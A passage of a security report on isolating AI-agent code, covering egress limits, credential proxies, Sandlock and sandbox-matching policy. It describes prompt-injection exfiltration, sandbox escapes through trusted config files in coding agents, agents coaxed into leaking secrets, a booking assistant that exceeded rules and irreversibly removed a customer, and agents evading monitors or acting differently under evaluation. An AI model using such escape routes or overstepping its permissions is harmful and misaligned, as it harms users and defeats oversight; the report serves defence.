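- blocking file writes outside the workspace, the folder the agent is working in
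- blocking writes to configuration files, wherever they are

Controls that are recommended but not required include using a kernel separate from the host's, limiting file reads, keeping credentials away from the agent, and regularly replacing the sandbox.

This order makes sense because injected code can use an open connection to steal data, or to give the attacker direct control of the session, without exploiting any flaw. It can also escape the sandbox by changing a file that runs automatically when the user next opens a terminal. An attack on the kernel requires a working exploit for an unpatched flaw, so an operator who starts with a separate kernel has blocked the hardest route and left the easier ones open. The attack on Snowflake's agent fits this reasoning, because the script used a way out of the sandbox, a network connection and stored login tokens that were all available to it.

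NVIDIA based the order on its red team's experience and did not publish attack counts. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* calls the same three controls "non-negotiables", but it takes them from NVIDIA, so it is not independent support.

The order also applies only to coding agents on a developer's machine. On a service that runs strangers' programs, attackers can already run code and may want other tenants' data, so a separate kernel is as urgent as network limits.

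NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, gives a different order, starting with control over who can use the agent, then a hardened sandbox, network limits and protection of credentials. The red team had spent six months testing agents, most of them used through chat. Several held an individual user's credentials but answered any authorised user on the company's internal network, so an attacker on that network could simply ask for something harmful. The July list accepts a Docker container as the sandbox, so it doesn't require a separate kernel either.

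NVIDIA says in the January guidance that the operating system should enforce these limits. The agent program can inspect a command before it runs, but it can't monitor or control what happens after the command starts another program. Rules in the operating system apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

### Blocking network connections by default

Under default-deny egress, the sandbox blocks all outgoing connections except those to destinations on an approved list. Anthropic's documentation describes how this works in Claude Code's sandbox, which users have to turn on:

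1. On Linux, a command starts in an environment with no connection to the user's network. It can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic.
2. The command asks the proxy to connect to a named host.
3. The proxy checks the name against a list of approved domains, which is empty at first.
4. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up its address. It normally refuses the connection if the name leads only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses, including one that cloud servers use to get information about themselves.
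5. If the name is not on the list, a person or a classifier may decide, depending on the settings. A strict setting makes the proxy refuse without asking.

NVIDIA also recommends restricting DNS, the system that translates host names into addresses, because an attacker can hide stolen data in the lookups. With these limits, the program in the microVM could not have sent the spreadsheets to the attacker's server.

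The July account from NVIDIA's red team gives some evidence that egress limits work. When an operator had set the limits up properly, the testers had to do everything through the agent. This slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable, partly because they had to restart sessions when the agent began refusing requests. The account is useful because it comes from the attackers, but it gives no success rates.

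The testers still often obtained credentials by persuading agents to search their own environments for secrets and report them in the chat, which no network rule blocked. This attack matters most when the attacker can talk to the agent, because someone who only planted text in a README would need another way to see the agent's replies.

### What permitted services can do for the code

Every approved destination gives the code access to whatever that service can do. Suppose the operator allows connections only to the company's cloud storage provider, which serves all its customers from the same domain. Injected code could copy the spreadsheets into the attacker's own account with that provider, and the proxy would allow the upload because it checks only the domain name.

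In *Sandlock*, a paper about a sandbox for agents, Wang and Zheng (2026) note that code allowed to reach an approved host may also reach endpoints an attacker controls on that host. They suggest rules that cover the request type and path as well as the host. An operator could then allow downloads from one folder and refuse uploads. To apply such a rule to encrypted web traffic, the proxy has to decrypt each request.

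A permitted service may also have more access than the code that uses it, and a flaw in the service can give the code that access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection but could install packages through Artifactory. Pillar's *Our Week of Sandbox Escapes Had Seven Real World Examples* (Karliner, 2026) argues that this one trusted component became the entire boundary.

The operator should therefore secure permitted services as carefully as the sandbox, which includes updating them promptly and tightly limiting their own connections. If the task doesn't need a service, it is better to remove it. For example, the analyst doesn't need a package registry if the charting package is already installed.

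### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

Network limits restrict where code can send a password. A credential proxy keeps the password out of the sandbox in the first place. Deno's *Security*, Docker's *Credentials* and Anthropic's documentation all describe versions of this design:

1. The operator stores the real key outside the sandbox and specifies which hosts may receive it.
2. The sandbox gets a placeholder, a meaningless string where programs expect to find the key.
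3. The code sends a request that contains the placeholder.
4. The proxy checks the destination. If the host may receive the key, the proxy puts the real key into the request and forwards it.
5. The service replies, and the code gets the answer without ever having the key.

If injected code sends the placeholder to an attacker, the attacker can't use it.

Setup mistakes can break logins or expose credentials. In Claude Code, the proxy must decrypt traffic to insert the key. If the operator forgets to enable decryption, the service receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the key remains safe. An operator can also tell Claude Code to hide only the part of a file that matches a pattern. If the pattern matches nothing, sandboxed commands can read the real file by default. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credentials to protect, so any credential file the operator overlooks is also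 exposed.

A placeholder protects a credential from theft but doesn't stop the code from misusing it. In the microVM example, the code could still request every customer's spreadsheets, and the proxy would add the real password to each request. If outgoing connections are unrestricted, the code could then send the files anywhere. An operator can easily allow this by accident in Deno's sandbox, a microVM that permits all outgoing connections unless the operator supplies a list of approved hosts.

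The operator can reduce misuse by narrowing what the key permits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a proxy for the web version of Claude Code that checks a request's content as well as its destination. When the code sends changes to a GitHub repository, the proxy confirms that they are going only to the branch configured for the session before it attaches the real login token. The analyst's agent could use a token that can only read one customer's folder and expires when the chart is finished.

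### Limiting reads and replacing the sandbox

Many coding sandboxes limit writing more strictly than reading. Cohen and Fogel report that Cursor exposed credentials in November 2025 because its agent could read the whole disk. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can write to only a few folders, but by default they can read almost the entire computer, including credential files. Cohen and Fogel wrote in a February comparison that these commands can read only the current folder. Because these accounts conflict, operators should check a product's current documentation and test its settings.

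NVIDIA's January guidance recommends read limits but does not require them, possibly because code without a network connection can't directly send away what it reads. The red team's success at getting secrets through chat weakens that reasoning, at least for agents that outsiders can talk to. Anthropic points out that any file Claude reads goes to the company that runs the model, with or without a sandbox.

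NVIDIA suggests several levels of read access. The operator first blocks the most sensitive files, and no user can override that block. The operator then allows the sandbox to read only the files outside the sandbox that it needs, preferably just while it starts. A person must approve any other read. The code for the analyst's chart needs only the spreadsheet, Python and the installed packages.

Over time, a sandbox collects downloaded packages, saved credentials and files from earlier projects, so replacing it limits what an attacker can find. The operator can create a new sandbox for every task or rebuild a long-running one on a schedule (NVIDIA's example is weekly). Deno starts each microVM from a clean disk image and wipes the disk afterwards.

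Replacing the sandbox also removes scripts left by an earlier injection, unless they are in a shared folder that the next sandbox opens. It can't recover stolen data or cancel a stolen password. Short-lived tokens help with credential theft because a stolen token soon stops working, even outside the sandbox.

### Files that programs outside the sandbox trust

The analyst's chart has to leave the sandbox to be useful, and so does a program written by a coding agent. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven ways agents could get around the sandboxes of the coding products Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The researchers, who also work for Pillar, found that the agent usually wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file or used its settings. Agents rarely had to break the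 sandbox directly.

| Product | Cause | Status in Pillar's report |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed everything except listed operations, and the list was incomplete | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could reach Docker's background service, which could run code outside the sandbox | Fixed |
| Cursor | An extension outside the sandbox ran a copy of Python that the agent had changed | Fixed |
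| Cursor | The sandbox identified Git's data by its usual location, but Git can keep it elsewhere | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex | A list of safe commands approved a Git command by name without considering its options | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Cursor | Cursor ran commands from a settings file in the project, outside the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The editor later ran a task that the agent had written into the project's settings | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |

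The Docker flaw affected products from three companies, but Pillar's report lists only one advisory for it, so operators should check each product separately. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says Google did not patch either flaw in Antigravity. Google considered them hard to exploit because a user would have to trust a hostile repository or fall for another trick. That is a weak reason to leave them unpatched, since programmers often work on projects from people they don't know.

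Pillar sells a product that monitors how programs use the files agents write, so it has an interest in making the problem look widespread. The developers' fixes and Google's response are good evidence that the flaws were real, but the report does not show how often attackers use them.

Under Biba's rule, a program that runs an agent's file should drop to that file's integrity level, but the editors and extensions in Pillar's cases kept the user's full permissions.

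One remedy is to protect the files that other programs run or take settings from. Anthropic blocks sandboxed commands from writing to Claude Code's own settings, certain editor settings and the scripts that Git runs automatically, even inside folders the commands may otherwise change. To exempt one of these files, the user has to turn off all the sandbox's file limits. NVIDIA likewise says only the user should be able to change such files, by editing them directly, and the agent should not be able to ask for approval to change them.

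A list of protected files may still be incomplete. A rule about settings files, for example, could easily miss the changed copy of Python in Cursor, because it was a program. NVIDIA therefore also recommends putting the whole editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox. In Claude Code, the sandbox covers only shell commands, while file tools, automatic scripts and any tool servers on the same machine run outside it. To cover all of these, Anthropic suggests running Claude Code itself inside a container or virtual machine.

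Neither remedy helps if the harmful code is in the program that the operator asked for, like the backdoors in Migdal's experiment. The program keeps its public label when it leaves the sandbox, so the operator should review it or run it in another sandbox. Tasks with simpler results allow a stricter rule. For example, the analyst needs only one image, so the operator can block every other type of file from leaving.

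### Sandlock

An agent can leak data only if it can read the data and send it out, and hostile text can lead it to do both. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta", and many useful tasks need all three.

Sandlock, which Wang and Zheng released in 2026, lets an operator divide a task into stages with different permissions. Each stage runs as a separate group of Linux processes, and a pipe carries its output to the next stage. For the analyst, the first stage could read the customer's spreadsheet and calculate the totals without network access, so hostile text that took over that stage would have no connection to use. The second stage could receive the totals, draw the chart and send it, but could not open the spreadsheet.

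CaMeL similarly separates the model that plans the work from the model that reads outside data. With Sandlock, the operator chooses how to divide the work and the operating system enforces that division.

Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock controls what each stage can do but not what goes through the pipe. A compromised first stage could therefore put false totals or a planted instruction into its output, and if the second stage is an agent that reads this output, it could follow the instruction. The analyst's operator could reduce this risk by accepting only a fixed number of months and totals. They also acknowledge that the operator has to divide the task sensibly. Sandlock can't detect whether a stage with network access has received private data it doesn't need.

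Permissions can also change while code is running. Sandlock can allow network access while a program installs packages and remove it before the tests start. It can also hold back file changes until the operator accepts them, so the operator can inspect the files before other programs use them.

On one workstation, starting a command took about 6 milliseconds with Sandlock, including about 5 milliseconds that Sandlock added. Docker took roughly 44 times as long. Starting 50 short commands would therefore take about 0.3 seconds with Sandlock and 13 seconds with Docker, if Docker creates a new container each time. Sandlock had no measurable effect on the speed of Redis, a widely used database, while Docker reduced it to about 76% of normal.

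Rules about particular hosts slow network traffic slightly, because a supervising process has to handle each message the code sends. This added about 35 microseconds to a round trip, or 0.035 seconds over a thousand round trips. A request to a language model takes between 0.1 and 10 seconds, so an agent's user would not notice the delay.

There is less evidence for Sandlock's security. It enforced the rules correctly in ten simple checks, such as trying to open a forbidden file or connect to an unapproved host, but none of the checks involved an attacker looking for a way around the rules. Sandlock also shares the host's kernel and does not try to protect against flaws in it. Wang and Zheng still recommend a microVM for services with hostile tenants, and an operator could run Sandlock's stages inside one.

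### Do these limits make agents useless?

Restricting an agent's access to the internet, the user's files or settings may make it much less useful. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic says its developers are more productive as a result. It also says that failures have become less likely but could do more damage, which is a reason to limit access as well as to grant it.

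Some limits make agents easier to use. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% because Claude could run commands inside the sandbox without asking. Fewer prompts should reduce approval fatigue. But the figure comes from the company that makes the sandbox, and Anthropic does not report how many tasks failed because of the limits.

Claude Code's sandbox also stops some legitimate tools from working. Most database programs and ordinary remote logins over SSH can't connect even to approved hosts, because they don't use the proxy. Some Git commands fail when they need to change a protected file. On a Mac, hiding a credential file makes it unreadable, so tools that log in with it stop working. These problems would hardly affect the analyst's chart, but an engineer who manages servers could run into them every day.

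Claude Code deals with some of these failures by letting Claude ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. In the mode that skips permission checks, the command then runs without asking the user for approval. The attack on Snowflake's agent used the same kind of exit, and operators who expect injection should turn off these reruns. Anthropic recommends giving a tool access to the one folder it needs instead of excluding the tool from the sandbox.

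NVIDIA says an approved exception should never last beyond a single action, because hostile code could use it later. But Claude Code lets users approve a host for the rest of the session or permanently. Asking every time would add to approval fatigue. If the work regularly needs a host, the operator can avoid both problems by setting a narrow rule for it in advance.

Unlike designs such as CaMeL, which prevent the planning model from reading outside text, these limits still let an agent read an error message, change its plan and fix a stranger's failed test. They only stop it from sending data to unapproved places or changing files outside the project.

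The objection is strongest for agents whose job is to change live systems. An agent that maintains a customer database needs permission to change records, and neither a placeholder password nor a list of approved hosts will stop hostile code from changing the wrong ones. The operator can limit the permission to certain records, but otherwise has to rely on the same backups and human approval that protect against accidental deletions.

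## One strict default, or a sandbox matched to the case

An operator can run all model-written code in a sandbox strong enough to contain an attacker's code, or choose a sandbox for each kind of task. The strict default adds unnecessary overhead to tasks that a weaker sandbox could handle safely. Matching the sandbox to the task avoids that overhead, but only works if the operator can tell which tasks those are.

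### Who recommends which policy

Agrawal (2026), in *Why, and how you need to sandbox AI-Generated Code?*, argues that running a model's code amounts to running untrusted code from the internet. He advises developers to always treat it like code from an anonymous contributor. The model may make a mistake, read passwords because that seems helpful, or follow instructions hidden in a document. Agrawal works for Cloudflare, which sells the sandboxes he describes.

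Rempe (2025) takes a similar position in *LLMs Writing Code?*, written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. She calls the model an "untrusted advisor" that may suggest code, but a trusted program or a person decides whether to run it. Her sandbox blocks outgoing connections and file changes by default, and a person must approve any code that modifies data or calls an outside service. OWASP (2025) lists unexpected code execution among its ten main risks for AI agents. According to a summary by the security company Aikido, the remedies include treating generated code as untrusted and running it in a hardened sandbox.

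Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, prefer to vary isolation by agent role. In their example, a "CodeExecutor" always runs in a Docker container, while a "ReportReader" might run directly on the host with read-only access. They argue that a full container is unnecessarily slow and costly for steps such as formatting a summary.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of trust for skills, which are reusable packages of instructions or code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. At the lowest level, the agent sees only a skill's name and description. At the second, it reads the instructions. At the third, the skill can act, but a person approves each action or a sandbox constrains it. At the highest, the skill acts without individual approvals, within permissions the operator set beforehand. A skill can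 move up after a reliable record, and a single safety violation moves it down.

The two policies are closer than they sound. Del Rosario and colleagues call a strong sandbox non-negotiable for any agent that runs code it has written, so only agents that run no such code can use a weaker one. Agrawal calls all generated code untrusted, but he chooses between two sandboxes based on what the code needs to do, regardless of who may have influenced it. Code that needs files, other programs or packages gets a container. Everything else gets an isolate, which is a compartment inside Chrome's JavaScript engine and starts in about a millisecond.

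Government advice combines a strict default with controls matched to the case. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote, tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. It also tells them to expand an agent's access and autonomy in stages, and to keep high-risk agents apart from the rest. The National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact*, also from the Australian government, tells an organisation to expect attacks if its agent connects to anonymous people, their services or their agents.

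### The argument for a strict default

1. Before the code runs, the operator cannot know what shaped it.
2. A wrong guess can cost far more than a stronger sandbox.
3. The operator should therefore choose every sandbox as if the code were hostile.

The first premise is true of most agents with web access, but not in every case. The analyst who charts their own figures in a closed context can list everything the model read, though a small risk of a poisoned model remains.

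The operator will find it harder to keep track of what shaped the code. Agrawal warns developers not to give untrusted code open network access, and says that trusting the code today is not enough because someone may change it later.

Agrawal supports the second premise by saying that an extra sandbox always costs less than a data leak. That is true of one sandbox and one leak, but the operator pays for a sandbox on every run and may never have a leak. The fair comparison is between the total cost of the sandboxes and the expected cost of the leaks they prevent.

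For a typical agent, a stronger sandbox often adds only modest overhead compared with the model calls, as NVIDIA also notes. But when a model writes a function once and a service then runs it a million times, those runs include no model call to mask the sandbox's delay. Agrawal says containers are too slow for a plugin that runs on every request.

### The argument for matching

1. Tasks differ in who can influence the code and in how much damage the code can do.
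2. The operator can tell these tasks apart in advance, and will notice when they change.
3. Lighter sandboxes save enough to be worth the trouble.
4. The operator should therefore vary the sandbox with the task.

The first premise is well supported, because a stranger using a public service has opportunities to attack that nobody has with the analyst's own file, but the second premise is weak.

A task that sounds harmless can turn out badly, which is a reason not to sort tasks by how they sound. In August 2026, an AI assistant booking gym classes in Australia changed the booking system to reserve them further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). Most people would have called this a low-risk task, the only kind for which the six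 agencies recommend using agents at all. A stronger isolation boundary would not have helped, because the agent did the damage in the booking system.

Popularity is no better as a guide. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack on ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the agent OpenClaw, where researchers found 1,184 malicious skills within weeks of its launch. An operator who promoted skills by download count would have started with the registry's most downloaded skill, which had nine vulnerabilities and a ranking inflated by 4,000 fake downloads.

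Jiang and colleagues would promote a skill for reliable behaviour under supervision, which is better evidence but still limited. A skill with a 3% chance of a violation on each run would get through 100 runs without one about 5% of the time:

*(1 − 0.03)^100 ≈ 0.05*

A skill that misbehaves only after a particular trigger could run safely any number of times before then. Jiang and colleagues also point out that a safe skill can become unsafe when a web page it relies on changes, and that planted text can make an agent misuse a privileged skill that nobody has altered. Demoting a skill after a violation protects later runs, but the first violation may already have emptied a database.

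Even a correct classification can go out of date during a session. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe systems that check permissions only at start-up, which lets an attacker exploit a stale "allow" decision later. A sandbox chosen at the start of a session has the same weakness if the agent later opens a stranger's web page.

The agent program could recalculate the integrity label before each command and send later commands to a stronger sandbox. The model must not make that decision, as Jiang and colleagues say about moves between their trust levels. A simpler method is to choose the sandbox for the least trusted material that the agent's tools could bring in. An agent with a web search tool gets the public label from the start, even if it never searches. The operator loses some of the savings but no longer has to notice every change.

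### Calculating the expected loss

A rough calculation helps with the cost premises in both arguments:

*expected loss = runs × share hostile × chance the boundary fails × damage*

All the numbers in the examples that follow are invented. Suppose an operator runs 1,000,000 programs a year and one in 100,000 is hostile. The boundary fails against 5% of hostile programs, and each failure causes $500,000 of damage:

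*1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $250,000 a year*

With a boundary that fails against 0.5% of hostile programs, the expected loss is $25,000 a year. The stronger boundary is therefore worth up to $225,000 a year to this operator, or 22.5 cents per run. A microVM would almost certainly add less than that in computing costs.

Staff time could change the answer for a small operator. With 10,000 runs a year and the same rates, the stronger boundary is worth only $2,250 a year, which would not cover much of an engineer's time maintaining virtual machines. A hosted sandbox or ready-made product might still be worth buying.

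The share of hostile runs is the least certain number. The stronger boundary would be worth about 2 cents per run if that share were one in a million, and $2.25 if it were one in 10,000. For an operator who can't say which share is closer to the truth, the formula is less useful for settling a close decision than for finding how common attacks would have to be to justify the extra cost.

### When an attacker chooses the target

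Attackers look for the weakest sandbox they can reach, but the formula treats hostile programs as if they arrived at random.

Suppose the same operator uses the stronger boundary for 900,000 runs and the weaker one for the 100,000 that seem safest. If the year's ten hostile programs are spread evenly, nine meet the stronger boundary and one meets the weaker:

*(9 × 0.005 + 1 × 0.05) × $500,000 = $47,500*

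An attacker who learns how the operator sorts tasks can get all ten programs sent to the weaker sandbox. The expected loss then returns to $250,000, the same as with no strong sandboxes.

An attacker's ability to get a program into the lighter sandbox depends on the rule for assigning code to it. If the sandbox is only for "short scripts that draw charts", an attacker can plant an instruction in data that someone will want charted. If it is only for agents that can't read outside text, an attacker can get a program into it only by poisoning the model or a package. A matched policy should therefore depend on who can add text to the agent's context, because an attacker can easily make a task look harmless.

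Attackers also choose what to steal, so the runs they reach are likely to hold the most valuable data, and an estimate based on average damage would be too low.

Failures are also correlated. If all ten hostile programs use the same exploit, they will probably all succeed or all fail. The expected loss is still $250,000, but it now comes from a 5% chance of losing $5 million. If failures were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of losing anything, and the total loss would usually be $500,000. A company that could survive losing $500,000 might not survive losing $5 million, so it has reason to spend more on isolation than the expected loss alone would justify.

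### False comfort from a strong boundary

The calculation so far includes only the damage that follows an escape. Suppose one in five hostile programs could steal $500,000 worth of data without escaping, by using a password inside the sandbox. Ten hostile programs a year would then cause another $1,000,000 in expected losses, whichever boundary the operator chose.

| What the operator does | Loss through escapes | Loss inside the sandbox | Total |
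|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker boundary, password inside | $250,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Stronger boundary, password inside | $25,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,025,000 |
| Weaker boundary, password removed | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 |
| Stronger boundary, password removed | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |

With these numbers, the stronger boundary alone reduces the total by 18%, while removing the password reduces it by 80%. An operator who labels all code hostile but only buys microVMs therefore keeps most of the risk. Agrawal avoids this by keeping keys outside the sandbox and blocking the network by default, which he considers the most important control.

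These internal limits have to vary with the task even under a strict default, because different functions need different permissions. In one of Agrawal's applications, for example, a generated function gets one method for querying a database, restricted to a single user's data, and a way to write log entries. The dispute between the two policies is therefore mostly about the boundary.

A strict default can also fail if it blocks ordinary work, because people will ask for exceptions. Each exception is a lighter sandbox chosen for a particular case, perhaps in a hurry, so the operator ends up matching sandboxes to cases without an overall plan. Recording each exception with a reason and an end date would at least make this visible.

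### Five cases

The labels below show who could have influenced the code, and what the operator should expect from it as a result.

| Case | Label | Boundary | Limits inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own spreadsheet | Operator: trusted, apart from mistakes | Container | No network; read-only input; one output folder; caps on memory, storage and time; packages installed in advance |
| A customer's upload | Customer: treat as prompt-injected | MicroVM or gVisor, new for each upload | That customer's file only; no network; no passwords; only the finished chart may leave |
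| A coding agent on a developer's laptop | Public: treat as prompt-injected | Virtual machine around the agent and the editor | Approved sites only; protected settings files; no access to the rest of the disk; short-lived tokens |
| A hosted service with many tenants | Public: treat as adversarial | A separate microVM for each tenant, deleted after use | No shared folders or keys; no outgoing connections by default; resource caps; little data on any one host |
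| Training or testing a frontier model | Operator by source, but treat as adversarial because of the model's skill | MicroVMs on machines kept apart from other systems | No internet or shared services by default; logs the agents can't change; staff who can stop every run |

When the code works on the operator's own spreadsheet, a strict default requires a microVM, while a matched policy allows a container because no outsider can influence the code. The container is enough if the operator blocks outside content from the agent's context and keeps a backup. Neither policy allows the code to run directly on the host. Del Rosario and colleagues make an exception for read-only agents, but this one writes Python. An operator who already runs microVMs for other work should probably use them here too, since the effort of maintaining two systems could easily outweigh the savings from the lighter one.

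For a customer's upload, a matched policy could justify a container if the planning model writes the program before anyone opens the file, as in CaMeL. The program would then have the operator label. But the file could still attack the library that opens it, and an identified customer may be passing on someone else's file, so the stronger boundary is a sensible precaution. Each customer also needs a separate sandbox. Agrawal makes no exceptions, even for demonstration apps, because a shared file system lets one user's code read another's data.

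On a developer's laptop, the disagreement is about familiar projects, but the public label is right for nearly every coding agent. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns developers not to let an agent act without confirmation on untrusted or unfamiliar code, which could suggest a lighter sandbox for familiar projects. But OWASP also lists issue reports, error messages and dependency changelogs as places where an attacker can leave instructions, and all of these turn up in familiar projects. If the laptop can't run a virtual machine comfortably, the developer should start with the three controls that NVIDIA considers mandatory and accept some risk from flaws in the shared kernel.

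Both policies treat code on a multi-tenant service as hostile, because tenants can request whatever they like, but the policies could still lead to different boundaries. Agrawal's method would put a tenant's short functions in isolates and larger jobs in containers. The record of restricted interpreters and containers against skilled attackers is a reason to put a virtual machine around both the isolates and the containers.

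Matching the sandbox to the case can go most badly wrong with a frontier model. Researchers write the tasks and no outsider supplies any text, so a policy based only on the source of the code would assign the model the same light container that suits the spreadsheet. That would have been the wrong choice for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A strict default avoids this error because nobody has to classify the model first.

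Even a strict default may be too weak for frontier testing if its designers had ordinary attackers in mind. A microVM does not protect outsiders on the internet or a service that the agents share. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking regularly whether agents can get past monitors and other safeguards. They also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Staying within its limits in one test is therefore not enough to justify giving an agent a lighter sandbox in the next.
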